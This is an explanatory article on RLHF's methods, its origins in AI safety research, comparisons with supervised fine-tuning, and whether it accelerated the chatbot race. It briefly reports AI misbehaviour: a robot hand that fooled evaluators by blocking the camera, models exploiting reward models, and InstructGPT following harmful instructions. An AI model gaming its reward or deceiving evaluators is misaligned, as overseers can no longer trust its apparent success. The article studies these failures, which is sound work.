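# Did RLHF's commercial success make it harmful, and what does it imply for interpretability research?

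## RLHF, interpretability and the question of dual-use research

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed its modern form in 2017. Several of them worried that future AI systems would pursue goals their makers never intended, and saw the method as a first step towards preventing that. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, and RLHF became a standard part of making commercial language models.

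Some people concerned about AI risk now consider RLHF a mistake because they think it sped up the technology they feared. Others think it changed the pace of AI very little and was worth doing. The argument now extends to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network and how that produces its behaviour. People also enter this field for safety reasons, and companies now fund it, so RLHF is the obvious precedent when someone asks whether interpretability could do harm too.

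### How RLHF works

A language model begins as a base model, trained only to predict text. Base models hold a great deal of knowledge but are awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows a large base model from Meta continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. A model that had gone through RLHF and related training answered in two sentences.

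The direct way to close that gap is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and training adjusts the model to imitate them one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. RLHF usually starts from a model that has already had some supervised fine-tuning, and trains it further using judgements about whole answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the language model against that reward model.

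Suppose a model writes two answers to the prompt "Why do we have leap years?" Answer A explains that the Earth takes about a quarter of a day more than 365 days to go round the Sun, so an extra day every four years keeps the calendar in step with the seasons. Answer B gives the length of a leap year and lists recent ones. Both answers are true, but a person who compares them picks A, and can do so without writing an ideal answer or defining what makes one good.

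That choice joins thousands of others in a dataset, and developers use the dataset to train a second model, the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score r. Training sets the scores so that the gap between them predicts what people choose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The probability that a person prefers A depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. This is the Bradley–Terry model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the odds that one player beats the other. For each comparison in which the person chose A, training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss, −log P(A preferred to B).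 If the reward model at first puts B one point ahead, it gives A a 27% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 1.31. Once A leads by two points, the loss is 0.13.

One reason to ask people for comparisons instead of marks is that marks are hard to keep consistent. OpenAI's first team to apply RLHF to language models tried marks out of ten. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that two good labelers often used the scale differently, and that their marks drifted as the model's answers changed.

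In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Using the reward model in place of a human makes the procedure practical. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million training episodes with at most 60,000 human-labelled samples.

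The stand-in is imperfect, though, and a model trained hard enough against it will find answers that score well and are bad. So developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the full reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability the starting model gave it, and β sets how much drift costs. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become twenty times likelier than it used to be loses 0.3 points. Leave the penalty out and the text falls apart. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded cheerful continuations of fiction with no penalty, they got strings of words like "easily easily easily!"

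In one training run, a bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, which made their separate effects visible. The model still wrote fluently, but it was trained to get the lowest possible ratings. Because the labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text low ratings, the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

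Even when the signs are correct, the penalty only limits the damage. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained summarising models with progressively looser penalties. As the penalty loosened, people judged the summaries to be better at first, then worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

Supervised fine-tuning avoids this failure because it has no score to exploit, but it has other limits. As Stiennon and colleagues point out, imitation treats an invented fact and a harmless synonym alike, because both depart from the example. It also offers no examples of what to avoid. Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, an early essay on learning from human judgements, adds that a model trained to copy people cannot easily learn to answer in the way that suits it best, such as by admitting that it lacks some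 piece of common sense that a person would have. But RLHF costs much more. The largest summarising model took about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning (GPUs are the chips that do this work), on top of thousands of hours of labelers' time. One of the main disagreements is whether the extra spending achieves much that careful imitation would not.

People now use the term "RLHF" more loosely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a reinforcement learning stage, and people often call this RLHF too. Lambert now treats RLHF as one part of "post-training", which covers everything done to a base model after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last of these replaces human preferences with a check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct,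 and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes it as the method of choice for teaching models to reason. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a rapid shift towards pipelines that combine imitation and reinforcement learning. The debate over RLHF's effect on the AI race is mostly about an earlier period, from 2017 to around early 2023, when much of the interest in post-training was in RLHF.

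### Why safety researchers built it

The 2017 work started from the difficulty of writing goals down. Nobody knows how to define scrambling an egg properly as a formula over a robot's sensors, and a rough formula encourages behaviour that satisfies the formula without producing what the cook wanted. Christiano and colleagues linked this to wider concerns about a mismatch between human values and the objectives of AI systems. OpenAI warned more bluntly in its announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), that getting a complex goal slightly wrong "can lead to undesirable and even dangerous behavior".

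Paul Christiano, the paper's first author, had been thinking about this since at least 2015. In an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what people want it to do, and guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes humanity's future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. He pictured a world in which machines do nearly all the important thinking and people have no practical way to take it back.

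In 2015 Christiano thought the simplest plausible strategy was to have people, perhaps with AI assistants, judge a model's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train the model to take actions they judged well. He did not expect the simple version to work indefinitely, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it could do damage too fast for anyone to correct. The remedies that interested him also relied on human judgement and AI help. In iterated amplification, people use AI helpers to break a hard question into parts they can judge. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human. Both need a model that can learn from a small amount of expensive human judgement. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought that was impractical, for reasons unrelated to the risk of AI treachery.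 The Arbital essay also says that the cost of feedback was already holding up experiments on AI control, and suggests training an evaluator to predict human ratings. RLHF was meant to resolve this practical objection so that researchers could start work on the more interesting ones.

Christiano joined OpenAI full time in 2017. He considered a cheaper demonstration with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a program playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot, and took three to five seconds to pick the better clip. They gave feedback on less than 1% of what the program did, and most tasks needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, while OpenAI staff spent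 two hours writing a reward formula by hand and got a clumsier flip. But a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only looked to the evaluators as if it had succeeded.

Language was the domain Christiano cared about most. He and Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, built a prototype in mid-2017 on an older kind of neural network, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by other researchers, set out a programme for building agents that follow a user's intentions by learning a reward function from the user's feedback. Geoffrey Irving formed a larger team at OpenAI in 2018, wanting to start with RLHF and then work on debate. The team's first project was the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues.

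The team worked with a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Five thousand comparisons were enough to make it continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Training worked less well for summaries, where what labelers rewarded was not quite what the team wanted. After 60,000 labels the model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. The labelers preferred these summaries to ones people had written, possibly because copied text is quick to check for accuracy.

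Irving left for DeepMind and Christiano took over. In the next paper, Stiennon and colleagues fixed much of this by using larger models, collecting labels in batches and supervising the labelers closely. The labelers ended up agreeing with the researchers 77% of the time. Christiano thought the result looked ready for production. Some of the team began applying it there, and that work, which Ryan Lowe came to lead, split off into a separate team. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to go back to theory, and Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper, took over the safety side.

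These researchers were open about the work having two uses. Ziegler and colleagues call it important "both from a capability and safety perspective". Stiennon and colleagues say they were motivated partly by concern about long-term misalignment. They also warn that the techniques are generic, that someone could use them to train a manipulative model, and that people may lose their jobs as models improve. They do not list a faster race between AI companies among the harms.

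### Interpretability and its tools

RLHF works on a model's behaviour from outside, while interpretability looks at its activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard under which researchers understand how a network makes decisions if they can use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other goal.

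Three tools matter most for the comparison with RLHF. One is the probe, a small classifier that detects a concept or behaviour from a network's activations. To build one, researchers collect inputs with and without a false statement, for example, record the activations, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. The probe only finds a correlation between the activations and the concept, so the network may carry the information without using it.

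Researchers use a sparse autoencoder when they do not know in advance which concepts to look for. This small network converts a model's activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of them active at once, and then rebuilds the original activations from those few. Researchers hope each feature will mean something to a person. The rebuilding loses information. In one test on OpenAI's GPT-4, using activations rebuilt by a 16-million-feature autoencoder reduced its text prediction to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

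Steering means altering a model's activations while it runs to change its output, for example by adding the pattern associated with a concept.

Interpretability's aims overlap with commercial interests. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous thinking among the field's aims, along with improving how models are trained and run.

### What "net positive" has to count

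Dual-use safety research is work meant to reduce AI risk that also makes AI systems more capable, useful or profitable. Such work is net positive if it reduces overall risk, after accounting for both the safety it adds and how much it accelerates AI development. Acceleration counts as a harm because it shortens timelines, the estimates of how long until AI is powerful enough to transform or endanger society, leaving less time to prepare.

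Both entries in the sum are counterfactual effects, the differences between what happened and what would have happened without the research, so a before-and-after comparison can't measure them. Their size depends heavily on replaceability, the degree to which others would soon have done the same work or an adequate substitute. If a safety team publishes a training method that a commercial lab would have found eighteen months later, the team is responsible for the effects of having the method eighteen months early. It is responsible for less if plain imitation would have produced most of the same results in the meantime.

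The replaceability discount applies to the benefits too. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, some of the safety research it made possible would also have happened, so a defender of the team cannot use replaceability to reduce the harm while claiming full credit for the benefits. The two discounts could differ in size, though, because a commercial lab might have built the useful part of the method and never studied how it fails.

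Arguments about RLHF often conflate three questions. One is whether RLHF made products better, which researchers can largely settle by training copies of the same base model in different ways and having people compare the answers.

Whether better products sped up AI is a historical question. The answer depends on whether RLHF removed a commercial bottleneck, meaning a problem that companies must solve before they can sell a technology widely, and on how soon they would have solved it another way. It also depends on what a delay would have done. Holding back a useful method may only build up an overhang, meaning capability that exists but that nobody has yet noticed or used, so that progress comes later in a jump.

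Judging whether the acceleration outweighed the safety gained is even harder, because it requires estimating the value of a month of delay and how much the research helps with systems that do not exist yet.

Whether RLHF improved chatbots, whether it sped up AI progress, and whether it did net harm are separate questions. RLHF could have made chatbots much more pleasant to use but sped up AI progress by only a few days, if imitation learning was about to achieve similar results anyway. It could have sped up progress by a year and still done more good than harm, if it gave researchers what they needed to align later systems. Even a small speedup would have done net harm if the safety gains proved worthless.

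## Controlled comparisons of RLHF with cheaper training methods

A language model trained with RLHF seems far more useful than a base model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions, but the gain is smaller over a copy of the base model that was trained on good examples.

### The InstructGPT study

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) made the best-known comparison in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They retrained GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, in three sizes with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

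OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, after testing how well they handled sensitive prompts. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier, supervised versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website, and the contractors wrote some themselves. About 46% asked for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions and 11% asked for ideas. The researchers took at most 200 prompts from any one customer, and tested the models on prompts from customers whose prompts were not in the training data.

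Training had three stages. Labelers wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Labelers then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so ranking was a quick way to gather data for a reward model. The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts, using the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm.

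Labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time (±3 points). A second group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information that wasn't in the text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

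In the first version of their paper, Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. In the conference version, they claim only that it did so "more often", and they thank two of the test's creators for pointing out that the automatic scoring had overstated the gain.

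Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both took far less computation than pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine performing a million billion operations a second. For the 175-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60. Reinforcement learning used about twelve times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning, but less than 2% as much as pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, putting more resources into this kind of training would bring a better return than building larger models.

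### How much credit reinforcement learning deserves

Comparing InstructGPT with plain GPT-3 measures the effect of all the training after pretraining, including the supervised stage, rather than RLHF alone. It also makes GPT-3 look worse than it was, because a base model does much better when the prompt shows it what to do. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for an opening text that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions. When GPT-3 was given the better opening, InstructGPT's win rate fell from 85% to 71%. InstructGPT won 73% of the time against a copy of GPT-3 fine-tuned only on demonstrations.

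The Bradley–Terry formula can be used to estimate how much each training stage contributed. A win rate of 85% corresponds to a lead of 1.7 points, and a win rate of 73% to a lead of 1.0. If the points add up, demonstrations account for about 0.7 of the 1.7 points and the later stages for the remaining 1.0, or about three-fifths of the gap. This estimate is crude because people's preferences may not fit on a single scale and the win rates have margins of error. By the same arithmetic, the hand-written opening added 0.8 points, slightly more than the 13,000 demonstrations did, although Ouyang and colleagues rank it below supervised training overall.

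Reinforcement learning also used more human work. It drew on rankings for 33,000 prompts that the supervised model never trained on, and nobody tested how well supervised training would have done if the labelers had spent that time writing more demonstrations. A smaller bias favored the supervised model. The researchers used reward model scores to choose which version of it to keep, so it had already benefited a little from the rankings.

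The choice of examples made a large difference too. The researchers fine-tuned other copies of GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to these copies nearly four times out of five, and both did worse than the copy trained on 13,000 labeler-written answers. Public collections are weighted towards tasks that are easy to mark, such as classification and answering factual questions, but these made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted. A company that tried imitation with such examples could easily have concluded that imitation did not work.

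The same problem affects OpenAI's earlier experiment on summaries, in which Stiennon and colleagues had people compare each model's summaries of Reddit posts with the posters' own. People preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model 61% of the time, and that of a supervised model ten times larger 43% of the time. But the supervised models had learned from the summaries Reddit users wrote, good or bad, while the RLHF models had also learned from the choices of closely monitored labelers.

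The RLHF models also wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of their advantage over supervised models at 6.7 billion parameters. The reward model was partly responsible for the extra length. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

A fairer test would have given the supervised model an equally expensive set of good demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to run this test but could not, because their data collection already cost so much. However, length and Reddit's writing standards do not easily explain one of their results. Their 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model, which had no training on news, summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned for that task, and much better than the supervised models trained on Reddit.

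Three years later, researchers at Meta and several universities tested how well a model could perform when fine-tuned only on good examples. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, without human comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit fiction forum, wrote 200 themselves in the style of a helpful assistant, and took the other 50 from a public collection.

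Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as that of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time, and at least as good as that of the more advanced GPT-4 43% of the time. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples. In tests on a smaller model, filtering the examples for quality raised scores by half a point on a six-point scale, while adding more examples of the same kind did little.

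Zhou and colleagues argue that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style to answer in. If so, a few examples of the right style should be enough. LIMA's performance fits both that idea and Christiano's view that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF.

LIMA's 65% figure against text-davinci-003 is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because it counts ties in LIMA's favour. The two also had different base models, so better pretraining for LIMA could have hidden an advantage from RLHF. LIMA showed that careful imitation of a thousand well-chosen examples could produce a good assistant, but it appeared six months after ChatGPT, and companies in 2022 did not necessarily know this.

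### Whether RLHF made models more capable

People may prefer a model's answers even if it can't solve any more problems than before. Many researchers expected human feedback to make models less capable, and called this loss the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning, their models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage.

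*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, found that how much performance a model lost through RLHF depended on its size. Crowdworkers talked with models of up to 52 billion parameters and chose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so that the researchers could train against it.

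RLHF lowered the scores of small models on a wide range of standard tests, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on zero-shot tests, where the prompt contains only the question, and scored about the same on few-shot tests, where it also contains worked examples. RLHF also made models already trained on code better at programming, which Bai and colleagues attributed to better instruction following. They warned that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

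The difference between zero-shot and few-shot results suggests that RLHF mostly made existing abilities easier to reach. A few worked examples show a model what kind of answer the user wants. RLHF seems to have trained the model to give that kind of answer without them, so examples helped less. This improves the product, because most customers don't want to write examples. But Bai and colleagues had no ordinary supervised version to compare with. Their nearest baseline was a model trained to act as if a standard set of instructions always preceded the conversation, so the study doesn't show whether ordinary supervised training would have made the same abilities as easy to reach.

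Comparing two of OpenAI's commercial models comes closer to answering that question. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and model outputs that labelers had rated seven out of seven. It trained text-davinci-003, released on 28 November 2022, with a reward model and PPO. According to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* (2022), Jan Leike said that the new model scored higher on human preference "without being fundamentally more capable" than its base model.

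Outside tests mostly gave similar results. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, ran six OpenAI models on 21 datasets covering nine kinds of language-understanding task. They judged text-davinci-003 comparable to text-davinci-002 on most tasks and worse on two, sentiment classification and semantic matching (deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing). But text-davinci-003 was the best of the six at semantic matching when the prompt contained no examples. The prompt also changed which model was better at judging opinions about particular features in one set of laptop reviews. Without examples, text-davinci-002 scored 86.4% and text-davinci-003 scored 83.8%. With three examples, the scores were 85.4% and 85.9%.

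Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* makes a stronger case for the RLHF model, text-davinci-003, though Scale had supplied the human feedback and so had an interest in the outcome. The company asked text-davinci-003 and the older text-davinci-002 to sort 250 Yelp reviews into positive, negative and neutral. With four examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 got 91.6% right and text-davinci-003 got 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews. With no examples, text-davinci-003 scored more than 30% higher than text-davinci-002 and about as well as text-davinci-002 did with examples. The newer model was also much better at writing rhyming poems. Its summaries were about 65% longer, and when asked for a single sentence, text-davinci-003 wrote 42 words on average, against 23 for text-davinci-002.

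The two models may have differed in more than training method. OpenAI told researchers that it generally used the best datasets available at the time, so even models trained in the same way could have different data. Labelers had also rated the outputs that text-davinci-002 learned from, so both models relied on human judgement. The comparison is between training a model to imitate the best outputs and optimising it against a reward model. It still helps us judge RLHF's commercial importance, since a company could rate and filter outputs without doing any reinforcement learning. If text-davinci-002 is a fair guide, such a company would have had a model with about the same abilities that needed more careful prompting and wrote less appealing text.

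### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments often have better controls, but they compare a wider set of methods. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that imitation can't teach a model to do what people can judge but not demonstrate. But developers can now use such judgements without the full RLHF procedure, for example through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on people's comparisons of responses. *Large Language Models* (2026) notes that DPO, though simpler, beat PPO in an early test on summarising Reddit posts.

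*Olmo 3* (2025), which documents the training of a family of open models in detail, shows what comparisons can add to imitation. The developers took a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and trained it further on pairs of better and worse answers. Training it to imitate the better answer in each pair lowered its scores on every test, while using DPO on the same pairs raised its scores. By that stage, the better answers were apparently not good enough for the model to improve by imitating them, but it could still learn from how they differed from the worse ones.

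Generating new answers during training also seems to help. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) compares two DPO runs that differed only in their training data. One used a fixed set of human comparisons, and the other used answers the model generated during training, scored by a reward model. The second run did clearly better, even though the reward model was trained only on the same human comparisons. This supports one of the ideas behind RLHF, that a reward model can get more out of a limited supply of human judgement.

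Several comparisons of full reinforcement learning with imitation also favour reinforcement learning. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) tests models on abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for some observations. It compares reinforcement learning with supervised training on machine-written reasoning for the same kinds of task, starting from the same base model. Reinforcement learning did better on every new task with one base model and on 9 of 11 with another. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning was consistently better for legal translation. It also cites Chu and colleagues, who found that supervised models tended to memorise their training examples and that models trained by reinforcement learning coped better with unfamiliar cases.

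In other experiments the advantage is small or depends on model size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares methods on school mathematics. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning scored 58.0%, supervised fine-tuning 54.4%, and ordinary DPO an average of 49.8%. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning did slightly worse than the best methods that learn from fixed data, and cost 46 times as much. On general reasoning tests unrelated to the training, the methods scored within half a point of one another.

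*Sequent-Prover* (2026) reports a similar result for formal reasoning that a computer can check. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 7,213 problems at least once after either supervised training or DPO. The DPO version solved only 25 problems that the supervised version never solved, and missed only 8 that the supervised version did solve. DPO mainly helped the model solve problems more reliably and give better reasoning.

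Preference methods and reinforcement learning therefore usually add to what supervised fine-tuning achieves, but how much varies with the model, the task and the quality of the examples. Developers of the most advanced models evidently think the addition is worthwhile. Jiang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning on a model's own newly generated outputs as the predominant approach for such models, including for reasoning and agents that carry out tasks.

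These results shouldn't be applied to 2022, because much of today's reinforcement learning relies on verifiable rewards rather than human preferences. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes the final stage of Olmo 3's training, which uses such rewards. Success at mathematics is weak evidence about whether a 2022 chatbot needed human comparisons to become pleasant to use.

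Imitation has also changed, because the examples can now come from models trained with RLHF. The supervised examples for one version of Olmo 3 include answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. OpenAI used RLHF to train GPT-4, so a model that copies GPT-4's answers gets some of the benefits of RLHF indirectly. Even if supervised fine-tuning on such data produces a good chatbot, imitation might not have worked as well if nobody had developed RLHF.

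### Rare failures

Most of these experiments measure average quality on ordinary prompts. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot also has to consider its worst replies, because a few of them can cause a scandal. Suppose a chatbot writes something disgraceful once in every 10,000 conversations. A test with 300 prompts, the number used for LIMA, would miss this 97% of the time, but in a million conversations a day it would happen about 100 times.

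In the InstructGPT study, labelers recorded whether answers contained sexual or violent content, insulted a protected group or gave harmful advice, but such answers were too rare to show significant differences between models. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare their assistant with professional writers. The crowdworkers preferred the assistant about 57% of the time, but nobody was trying to make it fail, and Bai and colleagues cautioned against assuming that the result would carry over to real use.

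RLHF's advantage over imitation may be larger when users try to provoke bad behavior than it is on average quality. Imitation gives the model no examples of what to avoid, and sensible demonstrations wouldn't contain the behavior these users are trying to provoke.

The early evidence is mixed, however. Anthropic's models were far easier to provoke into harmful replies when RLHF had rewarded only helpfulness than when it had also rewarded harmlessness, so the protection depended on what people chose to reward. InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness first during training, and the resulting model usually followed harmful instructions. When explicitly prompted to be toxic, it produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 did. On a standard set of prompts for measuring toxicity, the supervised model was the least toxic. But people liked its answers least, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that many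 were very short or broken.

Zhou and colleagues gave LIMA 30 potentially sensitive prompts, and it responded safely to 80% of them. It responded safely to six of the ten prompts with malicious intent, and was more likely to fail when the intent was only implied. A company would struggle to release a public chatbot with that record. But LIMA's training data contained only 13 examples about safety, so the test does not show what a serious effort at supervised safety training could have achieved.

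More reinforcement learning will not necessarily fix a rare weakness either. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning could repair a weakness created deliberately, by removing many high-risk cases from a diagnostic system's supervised examples. Before reinforcement learning, the system scored well overall but poorly on the rare cases. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour the model already shows at least occasionally, so if the model almost never handles a dangerous case correctly, the reward has little to strengthen.

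None of these studies gave hostile users both a supervised version and an RLHF version of the same chatbot and counted the serious failures of each. Public launches, such as Microsoft's launch of its Bing chatbot, expose a model to hostile users but have no control group.

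## The historical record from InstructGPT to the chatbot race

### From the developer interface to ChatGPT

On 27 January 2022 OpenAI made instruction-following models the default in its API, the paid service that lets other companies' software use its models. In the announcement, OpenAI called them InstructGPT and explained how RLHF worked. But the main instruction-following models it offered for most of 2022 were text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, and OpenAI's later index of its models lists both under supervised fine-tuning. The first model listed there as trained with RLHF is text-davinci-003, which came out two days before ChatGPT.

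For nearly all of the time InstructGPT was on sale before ChatGPT, customers were using models trained by careful imitation. Models trained with the full RLHF method had almost no time on the market. This weakens the argument, often made by people who doubt RLHF's importance, that InstructGPT was sold for most of a year without causing a boom.

Language models were already making money by then. In 2021, Microsoft's GitHub released Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code using an OpenAI model trained without RLHF. Some Microsoft executives objected that Copilot's mistakes would hurt the company's reputation, but GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, overruled them. Within a year of GitHub starting to charge $10 a month for it, Copilot's annual revenue had passed $100 million. Jasper, a startup that sold marketing copy written by OpenAI's models, raised money in October 2022 at a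 valuation of $1.5 billion. So companies could sell language models without RLHF, at least to customers who would look over the output before using it.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free website. According to the launch announcement, it started from a GPT-3.5 model, an improved successor to GPT-3, that had finished training early that year. OpenAI trained ChatGPT much as it had trained InstructGPT, except that the trainers also wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant.

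OpenAI's staff did not expect much from ChatGPT's release. According to Heaven's oral history for MIT Technology Review, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, they saw it as a "research preview" of a two-year-old technology and hoped the public's feedback would help them fix its flaws. Liam Fedus, a scientist there, said they had not wanted to oversell it as a fundamental advance. Jan Leike told Heaven that the same basic models had been in the API for almost a year, but that OpenAI had brought the system closer to what people wanted and put it in a chat window that anyone could open. The people who knew RLHF best evidently didn't think it was the only thing they needed to reach a mass market.

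ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated from web traffic data that it reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, which would have made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. By February 2026 it had 900 million weekly users, and in October 2026 it was the fifth most visited website in the world. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from about $2 billion in 2023. Both revenue figures cover all of OpenAI's business, including the API.

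### How competitors responded

The New York Times reported on 21 December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and moved teams onto new AI products. Google already had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but had kept it from general release. CNBC reported that at a staff meeting that month, Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, said the company had much more reputation to lose than a startup if a chatbot made things up.

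On 23 January 2023 Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI of several billion dollars over several years, which press reports put at about $10 billion. Two days later Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT* called the chatbot the world's hottest technology. The negotiations had begun before ChatGPT's release. Microsoft had invested its first billion in 2019, and the Wall Street Journal reported in October 2022 that talks about more money were advanced. ChatGPT's success may still have raised the sum or sped up the signing.

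The launches came quickly after that. Google announced Bard, which ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA, on 6 February. The next day, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented a chatbot inside the Bing search engine as a "new paradigm" for search to nearly 100 journalists and analysts at the company's headquarters (Oreskovic, 2023). OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March, and Anthropic opened its chatbot, Claude, to customers the same day. The Chinese search company Baidu followed with Ernie Bot on 16 March. Its shares fell 10% that day after reports that the demonstration was a recording, then rose 14% the next day when bank analysts tried the chatbot and liked it.

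Microsoft's part in this race also began before ChatGPT. *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's account of its safety work, dates the company's first tests of GPT-4 to the late summer of 2022. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that Microsoft was still fitting OpenAI's technology into Bing when OpenAI gave it a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT's release, and that some Microsoft employees worried ChatGPT would draw attention away from their product.

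If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, the public would therefore probably still have got a GPT-4 chatbot in Bing during 2023, and Google would still have faced a direct threat to its search business. ChatGPT made this happen sooner and on a much larger scale, because Microsoft and Google could both see 100 million people using a chatbot before they launched their own.

### Why ChatGPT took off

Paul Christiano explained the public's response to ChatGPT in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) and in the discussion beneath it. ChatGPT was easy to try, and OpenAI had trained it to talk to end users, whereas its earlier models were meant for developers. Most people also had not noticed how good GPT-3 was, or how much language models had improved since. He thought that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that the public would have noticed the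 progress eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out.

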